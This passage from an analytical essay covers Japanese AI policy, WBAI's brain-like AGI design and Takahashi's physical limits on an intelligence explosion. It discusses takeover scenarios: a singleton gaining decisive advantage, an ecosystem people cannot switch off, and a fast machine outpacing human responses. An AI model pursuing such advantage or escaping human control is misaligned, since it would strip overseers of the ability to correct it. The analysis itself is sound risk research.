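On 24 March 2017, nine days after the forum ended, the Cabinet Office panel, which also included Matsuo, published its own report. The members chose to study AI that already existed or would soon exist, and dealt with the long-term question in a separate column, "Will AI surpass human intelligence?"

The Advisory Board on Artificial Intelligence and Human Society began the column with films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. It then argued that real AI carries out specific tasks that programmers give it, and that AI could hardly set its own objectives and pursue them rationally. It did not rule out a threat from AGI or superintelligence, but called the probability that AI would form its own intentions and end the human race "quite low over the coming decades".

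This is a better answer to the films than to Bostrom, whose paperclip machine only pursues the objective people gave it. The panel admitted that learning systems sometimes depart from their programmers' intentions, which is close to Bostrom's concern, but it did not develop the point. It cited his book only to define superintelligence. It concluded by asking for a balance between realistic discussion of present technology and attention to the worst case, and gave the Future of Life Institute as its example of attention to the worst case.

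In *The Conditions for Feasible AI Technology*, the information scholar Toru Nishigaki (2019) called the idea that AI will outgrow humans and take their jobs a dream, and said that researchers should first work out how current AI could serve society at all. One reason was that current AI processes data statistically and therefore sometimes makes errors, so society needs ways to maintain systems and cope with their mistakes. The other was that people who trust too much in the autonomy of AI risk reducing human beings to mechanical data, which would lead to an oppressive society without freedom. To prevent this, he proposed education that treats information as social and living. He expected the AI boom to end before long unless these conditions were met.

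The first reason doesn't show that AI will stay below human level, because people make errors too, and a system can surpass them while still making some. The second holds whether or not a singularity comes. It is also a good argument against Article 9, although Nishigaki was not writing about the JSAI guidelines. If the danger is believing that machines are autonomous, preparing a place for them in society could increase that danger.

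As editorial chairman of the society's journal, Yamakawa planned a series on "Singularity and AI" from July 2017, in which specialists would discuss the singularity from a technical viewpoint. He hoped it would spread calmer views than the media did.

### The 2019 principles

By 2019, the government's main statement on AI no longer included loss of control. In it, the Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI set out seven principles, on human-centredness, education, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness with accountability and transparency, and innovation. The council did not mention AGI or superintelligence. It opened by listing environmental problems, economic disparity and the depletion of resources as threats to human survival, and it looked to AI to solve them.

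In these principles, AI is a tool that people decide how to use, and those who develop, supply and use it are responsible for the consequences. This is incompatible with the idea in Article 9 of AI as a quasi-member of society. The security principle calls for research on assessing and reducing risks and warns against depending on one type of AI, but its examples of danger are rare events and deliberate attacks.

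The council's task probably explains the change better than its membership, which included the AGI researchers Yamakawa, Matsuo and Kanai. The government had asked for principles on how society should adopt AI, and the council defined AI broadly enough to cover any highly complex information system. The ministry's conference was also shifting its focus from developers to users, and in August 2019 it issued guidelines for users of AI.

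The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications said that Japan had presented the 2017 draft and the Social Principles to the expert group preparing the OECD's recommendation on AI, and that the May 2019 recommendation was consistent with them for this reason. This is the ministry's view of its own influence, and broad consistency doesn't show that the comments on shutdown and reward hacking had any effect abroad.

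Takahashi said in a June 2024 talk that discussion in Japan had been active but had focused on immediate risks such as bias, copyright and false output, with "relatively little attention" to long-term ones. He was presenting ALIGN and had reason to stress this gap, but the 2019 principles support his claim.

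## Brain-like design as a route to safe AGI

The 2017 guidelines called for developers to keep AI under control but did not specify how. WBAI already had its brain-like design in mind, and some of its members hoped that such a machine would get along better with people than one that did not resemble them.

The fullest account of the method, Yamakawa's *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021), is mainly about accelerating the development of AGI, the aim stated in its subtitle, rather than about safety. Yamakawa argues that a general intelligence would need many learning mechanisms working together, and that engineers could combine them in so many ways that an automatic search through the combinations would take too much computing power for now. He proposes to search only among designs that resemble the brain, because it already has a fairly general intelligence.

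Yamakawa made the safety case mostly in his 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute, and Arakawa made it in a 2019 talk. The strength of the case depends on which parts of the brain WBAI copies and how closely.

### How much of the brain to copy

Yamakawa chooses to copy the brain at the mesoscopic level, between its large regions and the chemistry inside each neuron. A plan that shows only large regions, such as the neocortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum, gives engineers too little guidance to reproduce what the brain does. Simulating the chemistry inside each neuron would complicate the design and need far more computing power.

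The smallest unit at this level is the "uniform circuit", a population of neurons of roughly the same type in one brain region. He chose it because a receiving neuron identifies the type of the sending neuron biochemically, where the two touch, so it doesn't distinguish between cells in the same population. The population's output can therefore represent a single variable in a program, such as an estimate of how good an action would be. In some well-studied regions, the variables in existing models match uniform circuits. For most of the brain, neuroscientists don't yet have data this detailed, so WBAI has to use larger circuits.

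### Two matching graphs

WBAI's standard description of the brain, the brain reference architecture (BRA), combines two graphs, each a set of points joined by arrows.

One graph, the brain information flow, describes anatomy. Each point is a circuit, and each arrow is a bundle of nerve fibres that carries signals from one circuit to another. Circuits range in size from a uniform circuit to the whole visual cortex, and they may overlap. The entry for a uniform circuit gives the number of cells, the chemical they use to signal, whether they excite or inhibit other neurons, and the animal species. The graph doesn't depend on any particular task.

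The species matters because Yamakawa combines data from several. He uses mainly human data for the neocortex but often relies on rodents and other primates for the rest of the brain, and calls the result "chimeric". In 2021 he knew of no comprehensive count of human neurons by brain region, but for mice he could estimate the size of a connection by multiplying the number of neurons in one area by the proportion that project to another.

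The other graph, the hypothetical component diagram, describes function. It follows a format from software engineering in which each component does one job and passes a named result to the next. The diagram is hypothetical because nobody can guarantee that the brain works that way. One circuit can have several diagrams, and WBAI is willing to register contradictory ones so that it doesn't rule out a good design too early.

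Very few people can do both the neuroscience and the programming, but the two graphs let WBAI divide the work. People who know neuroscience prepare the BRA, and programmers who know little about the brain build from the component diagram as they would from any other specification.

### From anatomy to function

Researchers still have to work out what each circuit does. Neuroscientists usually look for activity that tracks something outside the brain, such as a cell firing whenever a rat is in a certain place. This works best in circuits close to the senses and muscles, or where the activity clearly follows behaviour. Most circuits mix many kinds of information, which makes their activity hard to interpret.

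WBAI's alternative is the Structure-constrained Interface Decomposition (SCID) method, which starts from the wiring and from the overall job of a region:

1. The researcher records the region's anatomy, checks that some component diagram could turn its inputs into its outputs, and settles both the boundary of the region and its overall function. These tasks run side by side.
2. The researcher breaks the overall function into smaller functions in as many ways as possible, keeping to the known circuits and connections. Each way gives a candidate diagram.
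3. The researcher rejects the candidates that conflict with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development. A surviving diagram assigns a function to each circuit and a meaning to each connection.

The method's advantage is that it can cover nearly the whole brain, because anatomists have mapped the wiring at this level, at least in rodents. Its weakness is that it treats the brain as if an engineer had designed it. Yamakawa acknowledges this but argues that the brain's mechanisms often serve a purpose because evolution shaped them. That is reasonable, but evolution can also give one circuit several functions, so the researcher may be imposing a neat division that the brain doesn't have. Elimination can also leave more than one candidate.

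### The basal ganglia as an actor and a critic

Yamakawa illustrates the BRA with the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Neuroscientists often compare them to a kind of reinforcement learning called actor-critic learning.

An actor-critic program has two main parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation. After each action, the program compares the result with the critic's estimate. If the result is better, the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action in that situation, and the critic's estimate goes up. If the result is worse, both change in the opposite direction.

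The size of the surprise is the temporal-difference error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the critic's estimate for the old situation, V(s′) is its estimate for the new one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a rat stands at a junction in a maze, where the critic predicts a reward of 2. The rat turns left and finds no food, but reaches a corridor where the critic predicts 5. If γ is 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. If the program corrects itself by a tenth of the error each time, it raises its estimate for the junction from 2 to 2.25 and the actor's preference for turning left by 0.25, even though the rat hasn't eaten yet.

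Yamakawa shows the anatomy and the program side by side and labels matching parts with the same letter. A population of neurons in the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, matches the component that calculates the value of each action, and one in the substantia nigra matches the component that calculates the temporal-difference error. The neurons in the substantia nigra release dopamine, so the dopamine pathway in the anatomical graph corresponds to the arrow that carries the error in the program. Two other uniform circuits match the remaining components, and a programmer could build all four components without knowing the anatomy.

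The example is easy to follow because neuroscientists had already worked out the function it describes. Yamakawa adapted his diagram from published models, so the example shows how to write down a known function but doesn't show that SCID can find an unknown one.

In *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model*, Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa (2021) tried the method on a harder case, the hippocampus and neighbouring regions, which support memory and navigation. They compared these regions to programs that let a robot build a map while working out its own position on it. They wanted to express this function as a probabilistic model, in which hidden causes, such as the robot's position, produce what the robot observes. Brain circuits contain loops, which such models don't allow. The team therefore sorted the connections into those that predict observations from hidden causes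 and those that infer causes from observations, and used the delay in nerve signals to spread each loop out over time.

The resulting design fits the anatomical evidence, most of which comes from rodents. But Taniguchi and colleagues describe the paper as a feasibility study, and they ran no new program or simulation. They argue that the design could work because it extends robot programs that already work.

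### Checking the resemblance

Programmers tend to make software less brain-like as they adapt it to a task, so Yamakawa wants two kinds of check on biological plausibility. One, which he calls adequacy, is whether the BRA agrees with neuroscience. A new piece of anatomy must not duplicate an existing entry and should normally rest on at least one peer-reviewed article. The components in a diagram must be able to perform the brain region's function, and the diagram must fit the recorded anatomy and physiology.

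The other check is fidelity, or whether the software follows the BRA. By 2021 WBAI had explored four measures:

- whether the program's connections match the anatomical graph
- whether each component behaves during a task as the diagram says it should
- whether its activity resembles recorded neural activity, for example in timing
- how well the whole system performs

Yamakawa also suggests deliberately damaging part of the software and comparing the result with the effects of mental illness or brain injury.

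These four checks measure how much a system resembles the brain and what it can do. None directly measures how it treats people, so a navigation program with no values could pass all four. A test of social behaviour could probably fit under the second or third check.

This method uses actor-critic learning and component diagrams, neither of which originated in Japan. Yamakawa named the British company DeepMind and Sandia National Laboratories in the United States as having similar approaches. He considers the standard store of design data to be new, and wrote in 2021 that neighbouring fields had made no progress in accumulating anything like the BRA.

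### Would a brain-like machine share human values?

Yamakawa expected an AI modelled on the brain to acquire human values more easily. He told the Future of Life Institute that it would also be easier to talk to, even if it became more intelligent than people. He gave the example of an AI that looks after children and has to understand what a child feels, and added that this seemed equivalent to what the institute and others called value alignment. He apparently started from the design and only later connected it with this term from abroad.

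The premise is that machines built like people will want and understand similar things. Everyday life gives this some support, since people have similar brains and usually understand one another. Arakawa (2019), in *Socially Beneficial Agents with Biologically Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, gives much the same reason, that a similar constitution provides a common background. But he wasn't certain, and his slide has question marks after both "easier to understand each other" and "easier to communicate".

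The 2021 paper adds little beyond a short passage on applications, where Yamakawa expects brain-based AI to have "familiarity with humans" in communication and suggests that findings on human cognitive impairment may help with problem behaviour in such AI. Neither he nor Arakawa reports a test of the claim about values. Such a test would need a working brain-like system with something one could reasonably call values.

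The part about communication is also much less convincing than it was in 2017. Language models now talk fluently with people, even though their developers did not connect them like the regions of a brain. But an AI could understand a person without caring about them, so the more important part of the claim is still open.

Arakawa himself raised the objection that some humans are "really bad" and humans can be mentally ill, so a faithful copy might be too. He replied that a simulation would help people understand human badness and then control it in AI, and that simulating mental disorders might even lead to cures.

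This reply works better for illness than for cruelty. A researcher can study a disorder by simulating one small circuit, without building a powerful mind. To study cruelty in a machine that plans and deals with people, researchers may have to build the dangerous machine first and contain it while they learn from it. Power is another concern, because people who behave well among equals might not do so if they could think much faster than everyone else and copy themselves.

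### Copying the cortex without the kindness

Steven Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes as a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has made a more specific objection. He has published a series of posts on the safety of brain-like AGI since 2022, and *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (Byrnes, 2026) summarizes his latest revision.

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and most of the rest of the brain. It starts with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains evolved reflexes and drives, and it supplies the reward signals that train the learning subsystem. He thinks every human desire, including compassion and the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from those rewards.

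If he is right, copying the learning subsystem would reproduce human intelligence but not human kindness. The actor-critic formula helps explain why, because it includes a reward, r, without specifying what the reward is for. A squirrel's brain might reward burying nuts, a human brain might reward the respect of others, and a company could reward the same learner for a growing bank balance. Byrnes describes the reward function as a slot in the source code that programmers can fill however they like. He expects the wrong code to produce an AGI that is callously indifferent to people, and he says no one yet knows the right code.

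He gives several reasons for placing the source of kindness in the steering subsystem:

- If programmers set the reward to zero in MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games, it would act at random forever and would never start to fight for justice.
- Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, as well as others that control aggression. Byrnes expects the same in humans.
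- A system that only learns to predict its senses learns how the world is. By a well-known philosophical argument that goes back to David Hume, no conclusion about what ought to happen follows from that alone.

He also points to people who have very little sympathy for others but are intelligent and plan well. Social instincts therefore can't be necessary for general intelligence, and a developer who wants only the intelligence could leave them out.

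Byrnes lists the psychologist Steven Pinker and Josh Tenenbaum's school among those who would probably deny that the cortex learns from scratch. If they are right, a copied cortex might come with some inborn understanding of other people, but not necessarily with any concern for them.

WBAI's partial answer is to copy the whole brain. Its basic diagram includes the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and a complete BRA would also cover the brainstem and hypothalamus. But the order in which people build these parts matters, because Byrnes (2024), in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, expects developers to leave out whatever they can to make their work easier. The 2021 paper gives little reassurance about this. Yamakawa writes that missing data on signalling chemicals are not a major problem for the regions involved in higher intelligence, since researchers have studied those in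 detail, but that WBAI may need more data for the areas below the cortex, which include the hypothalamus and brainstem. The one brainstem project he mentions is about eye movements.

The two positions are closer than they look. One of the two routes Byrnes wants people to explore is to learn how human social instincts work and deliberately build them into an AGI, with some of the worse ones weakened or removed. A BRA that described the circuits behind those instincts well would be useful for that. Even then, he doubts anyone could guarantee the outcome, since the copy would be incomplete and the machine would probably not grow up with a human body among other people.

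### Would joint development prevent a single owner?

WBAI's founders hoped that if many people built an AGI to a common plan, nobody could claim it as their own. The BRA makes this kind of cooperation more practical because its format doesn't depend on any one programming environment and people without training in neuroscience can contribute.

It should also help separate teams combine their work, though in 2021 this was still a plan. If two teams build programs for different tasks without a shared design, nobody can easily tell which parts of the two programs do the same job. If both teams follow the BRA, each labels its components with the brain circuits they represent. Engineers can then find the parts that belong to the same circuit and keep the more faithful version or merge the two.

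All of this supports the claim that many people could build AGI together, but it doesn't show that they would share ownership of it. A company could take a public design, train a system on its own computers, and keep that system to itself. Yamakawa claimed that ownership would be shared only if WBAI first succeeded in controlling the architecture's development, and he didn't explain how a small non-profit would do that. WBAI has found that some volunteers and outside researchers will take part, but it can't yet test who would own the result.

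### Could people inspect the modules?

Arakawa gives another argument for safety in his slides. Machine-learning systems are generally black boxes, and he thought that simulated humans might "cast light into the boxes". This assumes that people can understand a system more easily if they know what each part is for.

The component diagram gives this some support, since it defines the function of every component and the meaning of every signal between them. An engineer who saw the rat make a bad turn could check whether the critic's estimate was wrong or the actor had failed to use it. WBAI's way of building software also helps. Programmers first connect simple components that follow fixed rules, then replace them one at a time with components that learn, so they can see which replacement changed the system's behaviour.

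However, the diagram only describes what a component is supposed to do. Yamakawa admits that machine-learning components often behave somewhat differently from the design. He also admits that they quickly become harder to control when several work together, and AGI would need a great many of them.

Byrnes is doubtful about inspection for a related reason. Knowing that a component is the "critic" reveals little about the millions of things it has learned. Some of those may be impossible to put into words, like the habits of a charismatic salesperson. The system would also keep learning, so inspectors would have to keep stopping it to inspect it again, and a competitor who never stopped would get ahead. He thinks these problems would remain whether or not a brain-like AGI is easier to interpret than a language model. He still supports interpretability research as one part of a plan.

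Arakawa gave no experimental support for the argument about black boxes, and WBAI's fidelity checks don't settle it. Researchers could test it on a small scale, for example by hiding a fault in a brain-like program and in an ordinary program of equal ability, then comparing how quickly engineers repair each.

Researchers outside Japan have made similar arguments. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), at the University of Washington, argue that current foundation models (large models trained for many uses) ignore important components of brain-like intelligence. They propose adding actions, compositional structure and episodic memory, which they say could make AI safer, more interpretable and more human-like. Their approach is less demanding than WBAI's because it borrows a few principles from the brain and doesn't need a map of the whole brain.

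### Does building AGI faster add to the danger?

WBAI wants AGI to arrive sooner, which would leave less time to learn how to make it safe. Byrnes compares the problem with nuclear power, where Enrico Fermi had worked out how to stop a chain reaction with control rods before he started to build the first reactor. For AGI, Byrnes would like at least a rough solution ten or twenty years in advance. A public design that programmers could use without learning neuroscience would also help those who ignore safety.

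Yamakawa had reasons to want AGI developed quickly. He told the Future of Life Institute that its greatest benefit would be faster progress in science and technology, which could help with environmental problems, food and the settlement of space. Humanity would be much harder to wipe out if it spread beyond the reach of any weapon. He also thought that a whole brain architecture could be the first AGI people see. If a less human-like machine would otherwise come first, developing the human-like one faster might reduce the risk.

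That argument holds only if WBAI's approach is both competitive and safer, and nobody has shown that it is safer. If the approach is slow, it adds little danger and little protection. Yamakawa's later doubts about human control also make it harder to defend speed on safety grounds.

### WBAI in 2025 and 2026

WBAI's early work was mostly on tools and events. By 2017 it had Life in Silico, an environment for training and testing AI, and BriCA, a platform for connecting learning modules. In 2019 it promoted the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest in which software agents took tests inspired by animal intelligence. Of the $32,000 in prizes, $4,000 was for the most biologically plausible entry. Arakawa said that year that WBAI mostly supports other people's research rather than doing its own.

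More recent work by its circle is largely about the BRA. The University of Tokyo's *Publications* lists work from September 2023 on an editorial system for collecting hypotheses about brain functions, and data on part of the hippocampus from the first international whole brain architecture workshop in July 2024. Yamakawa, in his call for *The 2nd International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop*, presents such data as standard design specifications for AI inspired by the human brain. *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of NY24CanonicalCorticalMicrocircuitsInference*, by Yamauchi, Tawatsuji and colleagues, describes the six-layered circuit that repeats throughout the mammalian neocortex and a model of how it might draw inferences.

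Yamakawa's 2021 roadmap has four milestones: an anatomical graph of almost the whole brain, component diagrams to match it, software that integrates them, and finally a search for AGI among designs that researchers keep updating as neuroscience advances. Data on single regions and circuits contribute to the first two. With so much work left, this route seems unlikely to meet WBAI's 2030 target.

The group is still active. On 30 May 2025, Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025) gave the opening talk in a session that Yamakawa helped organize at JSAI's annual conference, and other WBAI researchers spoke after them. Yamakawa's *WBAI Incentive Award 2026*, a call for nominations from April 2026, offers 50,000 yen for contributions to brain-inspired AGI and mentions an eleventh symposium planned for that summer or autumn. The call does not mention safety or language models. One of the 2025 winners,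 Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, studies natural intelligence with embodied agents and whole-brain data. Another, Meysam Hashemi, models individual patients' brains, which is closer to medicine than to AGI.

Kenji Doya of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology worked on the neocortex data with Yamakawa. In an abstract for CiNet's *11th CIC Abstracts* (2026), he writes that language models have superhuman knowledge and skill in words and code but need huge amounts of data and computation. He thinks acting in the physical world is still a challenge for AI. This is Doya's view, not a WBAI statement, but it is probably the best reason to keep studying the brain now that other methods are ahead.

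Byrnes thinks the brain-like route still matters for safety even though language models came first. In 2024 he estimated the chance that AGI will be similar enough to the brain for his work to apply at well over half. In his 2026 revision he argues that language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text, which may be why they more or less follow instructions in a common-sense way. A brain-like AGI would learn mainly by pursuing rewards, so he expects that imitation wouldn't make it behave the same way. The contrast may be less sharp than he suggests, because developers also train language models with rewards, including rewards based on human feedback.

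## Takahashi's physical limits on an intelligence explosion

WBAI wanted to build a machine about as general as the human brain. Takahashi, one of its leaders, asked how far beyond that level such a machine could go. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" for a process in which machines design ever better machines (Ord, 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

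Takahashi revised his June 2018 conference paper for JSAI's journal that November, and an English translation followed in 2023. He looked for the limits that would determine which path the future takes, rather than giving dates or probabilities.

### The four outcomes

- **Singleton:** One superintelligence improves itself until it has a decisive strategic advantage, in Takahashi's strict sense of a countermeasure to every possible move.
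- **Multipolar:** An agent could in principle gain that advantage, but treaties, politics or rivalry between the machines prevent it. A shift in power or an act of terrorism could still produce a singleton later.
- **Ecosystem:** Machines reach a limit before any of them can gain the advantage. They come to depend on one another, and people depend on them, so nobody can switch the whole system off, just as nobody can now switch off the internet.
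- **Upper bound:** Machines designed by people, and the descendants of those machines, stay below human level and can't operate without human instructions.

The members of an ecosystem could be less intelligent than people, about as intelligent, or superintelligent. A superintelligent ecosystem would differ from the multipolar outcome only in that no member could ever take over, so people living in one might not know which it was.

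Takahashi assumes that anything physics allows will be built if someone invests enough, and that someone will invest if it pays. He also assumes that new technology spreads at a constant rate and that imbalances of power even out over time, unless chance makes one permanent. The last two assumptions favour a world of many agents even before he considers physical limits.

### Autonomy and self-improvement

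Six constraints determine which outcome occurs. The first, autonomy, is whether a machine can handle exceptions and changing surroundings without instructions. Takahashi saw no physical obstacle because he held the materialist view that a system computing the same things as the brain would have the same abilities. He was unsure only whether anyone could build an autonomous machine at a realistic cost. If they could, he expected such machines to spread quickly, because a machine is more useful the longer it can work alone.

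The second constraint is whether a machine can design something faster or more capable than itself without using more computing power. Takahashi treats this as an engineering problem that depends on modularity. A system with ten modules, each of which could be built in 100 ways, has 10²⁰ possible designs, far too many to try. If engineers could test each module separately, they would need only 1,000 tests. Real modules affect one another, so the saving would be smaller. In 2018 nobody had shown that a human-level mind could be divided into modules that can be tested separately. The time needed to predict or simulate the effect of each change also limits how fast the machine can improve.

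The upper-bound outcome occurs only if both of these constraints hold. For example, people might fail to design a human-level machine but still design a weaker one that improves itself past human level.

The upper-bound outcome looks less likely now than it did in 2018 because, as Ord notes, AI already helps write the code for new AI systems and runs experiments to improve them. But partial automation may still leave a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of interdependent tasks, some of which only humans can do. In such a model, making AI cheaper to run helps less and less unless it can also do the human tasks. Limited autonomy could therefore slow an explosion for some time without ruling it out.

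### The energy argument

The third constraint is thermodynamic efficiency. Ordinary computing destroys information. If a computer adds two numbers and keeps only the answer, 5, nobody can tell whether it started with 2 and 3 or with 1 and 4. Destroying a bit of information releases at least k_B·T·ln 2 of heat, known as the Landauer limit, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the limit is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

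Takahashi compares this with the roughly 10⁻¹⁷ joules that a modern computer uses to switch one element. He then estimates that a floating-point operation (a basic calculation on numbers with a fractional part) with N bits of precision destroys between N and N log N bits. For N = 10, that is between 10 and about 33 bits. Some of his rounded results don't follow from these inputs:

| Quantity | Takahashi's figure | Recalculated |
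|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit at 300 K | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J | 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ J |
| Switching energy compared with the limit | about 10,000 times | about 3,500 times |
| Least energy for one 10-bit operation | about 10⁻¹⁸ J | 0.3 to 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ J |
| Least power for 10¹⁶ such operations a second | 10 milliwatts (implied) | 0.3 to 1 milliwatt |

Takahashi estimates that the human brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second on about 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per operation. By his rounded figure, a perfect conventional computer could do the work of 1,000 brains using the power of one brain. The corrected range is roughly 10,000 to 35,000 brains.

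Takahashi concluded that physics doesn't forbid an ordinary device that computes as much as a brain, and that going far beyond human performance on conventional computers would take a great deal of energy. The corrected figures strengthen the first conclusion and weaken the second. Both conclusions depend on equating one brain operation with one 10-bit calculation, which is a very rough comparison.

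Current machines are far from the Landauer limit. In a worked example in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) assume that a training computer performs 2.5 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. Each operation then uses 4 × 10⁻¹² joules, at least 40 million times the theoretical minimum, and matching the brain's 10¹⁶ operations a second would require 40 kilowatts. At that efficiency, a one-gigawatt data centre could match about 25,000 brains. Takahashi and Hayashi attribute the diminishing returns from larger training runs to algorithms and engineering losses, and describe the Landauer limit as a reference point far beyond today's hardware.

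The limit also applies per joule, so a machine can erase more bits by using more energy. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) expresses the limit as a cap on how many bits a facility can erase per second, which rises with its power supply. Energy would therefore limit an intelligence explosion only very late, once the machine had nearly perfect hardware or had run out of new sources of power.

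Takahashi mentions reversible computing, which includes some quantum and DNA computing, as one possible way to avoid the Landauer limit altogether. It doesn't destroy information, so the limit need not apply. But Takahashi and Hayashi point out that the heat it releases approaches zero only if the computation runs ever more slowly, and that preparing the blank memory it uses also takes energy. The delay might be too long for a machine competing with fast rivals.

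### New hardware takes time

The fourth constraint, updating the hardware, would probably matter much sooner. Once a machine has optimized its design, it needs better physical components to improve further. It has to form and test hypotheses about them, and a physical experiment takes as long as the process it studies. Simulation often doesn't help, because simulating unfamiliar physics in enough detail usually takes longer than the real process.

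Ord reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics of feedback loops. He describes a model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, in which artificial researchers run on the computers they improve. Doubling the computers' speed takes two years the first time, one year the second, six months the third, and so on. The times add up to four years, at which point the speed becomes infinite. Ord shows that this can happen only if the time each round of improvement takes falls towards zero quickly enough. He considers that very unlikely, since designing the next generation of chip-making equipment can take decades and designing a better training run takes months.

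Takahashi's minimum loop time rules out an infinite intelligence explosion, but progress could still be fast enough to be dangerous. If the doubling time in Solomonoff's example stopped falling at three months, the computers would still become 16 times faster every year, and about a million times faster in five years. Other limits would probably slow this growth before then.

He also makes an exception for machines whose design is still poorly optimized, which could improve through software alone. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tested how large that exception might be. It examined whether AI companies can use more research labour in place of computing power for experiments, based on 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

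The answer depended on the model. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A software-driven explosion looks possible if the elasticity is above 1 and new ideas don't become too hard to find, but a shortage of computing power would probably stop it if the elasticity is below 1. Their basic model gave 2.58. A second model, in which experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero means that extra researchers are almost useless without extra experiments.

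Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two. They also had to assume that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing power for research as for training. So nobody yet knows whether slow hardware would hold back the early stages of an explosion, when software still has room to improve.

### Why a small lead is worth little

The fifth constraint, relative advantage, is the most important for distinguishing the ecosystem scenario from the singleton scenario. Takahashi imagines agents with similar amounts of mass and energy, each with incomplete information about the others. An agent can get ahead by predicting what its rivals will do, but its forecasts must reach further ahead than their response time and the delay in communicating with them.

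Prediction can become exponentially harder the further ahead an agent looks. If a rival has ten plausible moves at each step, an agent that considers every sequence has to examine 10 possibilities for one step, 100 for two and 1,000 for three. Ten times the computing power then lets the agent look one step further. A 10 per cent lead in computing power adds about a twenty-fifth of a step, and a thousandfold lead adds only three steps. Takahashi concludes that an agent would need "overwhelming superiority at exponential scales" to be sure of its advantage. Ord likewise expects that even a perfect reasoner might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents.

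Takahashi's claim that extra computing power generally brings only a logarithmic benefit is too broad. He infers it from his observation that many problems need polynomial or exponential amounts of computation, but it follows only for the exponential ones. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, four times the computing power handles a problem twice as large.

A small gain in foresight can also give a large advantage. Chess ratings, as Ord explains, are logarithms of a player's odds of winning, so a program that gains a constant number of points with each doubling of its computing power multiplies its odds by the same factor each time. If that factor were 1.5, ten doublings would turn an even match into odds of about 58 to 1, even though the program might search only a few moves further ahead.

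Takahashi could correctly reply that 58 to 1 still isn't a countermeasure to every possible move, but an agent could take over the world without meeting that standard. A singleton is less likely under his definition partly because the definition is so strict.

### How a chance lead could become permanent

In Takahashi's account, an agent that starts with only a small advantage has one way to make its lead decisive. It might gain extra resources by luck and use them to pull ahead before the others catch up. He compares this to a "frozen accident", a chance event in the history of life that later evolution can't undo. His 2018 abstract defined the singleton as the "first and single" superintelligence, and being first is one obvious way to get such a lead.

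The danger of a winner-take-all result depends on how quickly the leader improves compared with how quickly its technology spreads. If a rival is always six months behind and capability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If capability doubles every month, the same delay makes the leader 64 times as capable. Ord therefore expects self-improving AI to make a winner-take-all result more likely. Technology spreading at a constant rate, as Takahashi assumes, offers much less protection when progress speeds up.

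Even 64 times the computing power would add fewer than two steps in the ten-move example, so the leader would have to make its lead more lasting. Takahashi describes two ways to do this. In an outward explosion, the agent takes control of most of the world's computing resources. In an inward explosion, it keeps rebuilding its own hardware and expands its lead exponentially. He thinks the outward route would work only under many strict conditions, because the agent would have to overcome its rivals and the limits of distance.

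### Distance and the speed of light

The sixth constraint is distance, which Takahashi calls locality. A mind spread over a large area has to wait for signals to travel between its parts. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, while the brain's response time is around 100 milliseconds. A planet-sized mind could therefore be roughly as quick as a person, but a machine 300 metres across could send a signal from end to end in a millionth of a second. To outpace other machines, an agent has to stay compact, which limits how much computing power it can use for fast decisions.

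Placing copies of itself around the world would help the agent only partly, because the copies would have to agree with one another. Takahashi cites two results about distributed computing. When a network splits, its parts must either stop answering some requests or risk giving inconsistent answers. If even one machine may fail, no procedure can guarantee that the group will reach agreement in a finite time. He admits that engineers can often get around these problems by waiting, but this slows the agent down.

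Takahashi uses the same constraint to argue against American writer Vernor Vinge's idea that a computer network might "awaken" as a superintelligence. Such a network would respond too slowly to predict and manipulate events well, so he expects this scenario to end in the ecosystem or upper-bound outcome. This conclusion seems too strong if the network's opponents are people, who also respond slowly.

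### Superior to whom?

Takahashi's analysis concerns whether one agent could dominate all the others, but people could lose control well before that. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) considers a scenario in which one or more superintelligences have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. Several machines could have that advantage even if none of them could defeat the rest.

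The limits on prediction also protect people less than they protect rival machines. Governments may take weeks to respond to a crisis. A much faster machine wouldn't have to forecast the whole response, because it could watch events and adjust its plans. It would need answers only to the moves people could make in time. People do start with one large advantage because they control the power stations, factories and computers. Takahashi's assumption of roughly equal resources leaves out this advantage, which would shrink as people let machines run more of that infrastructure.

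The ecosystem outcome is therefore not safe by default. Its members might stop one another from taking over, but people still couldn't switch it off or predict what it would do.

### What Takahashi took from Bostrom

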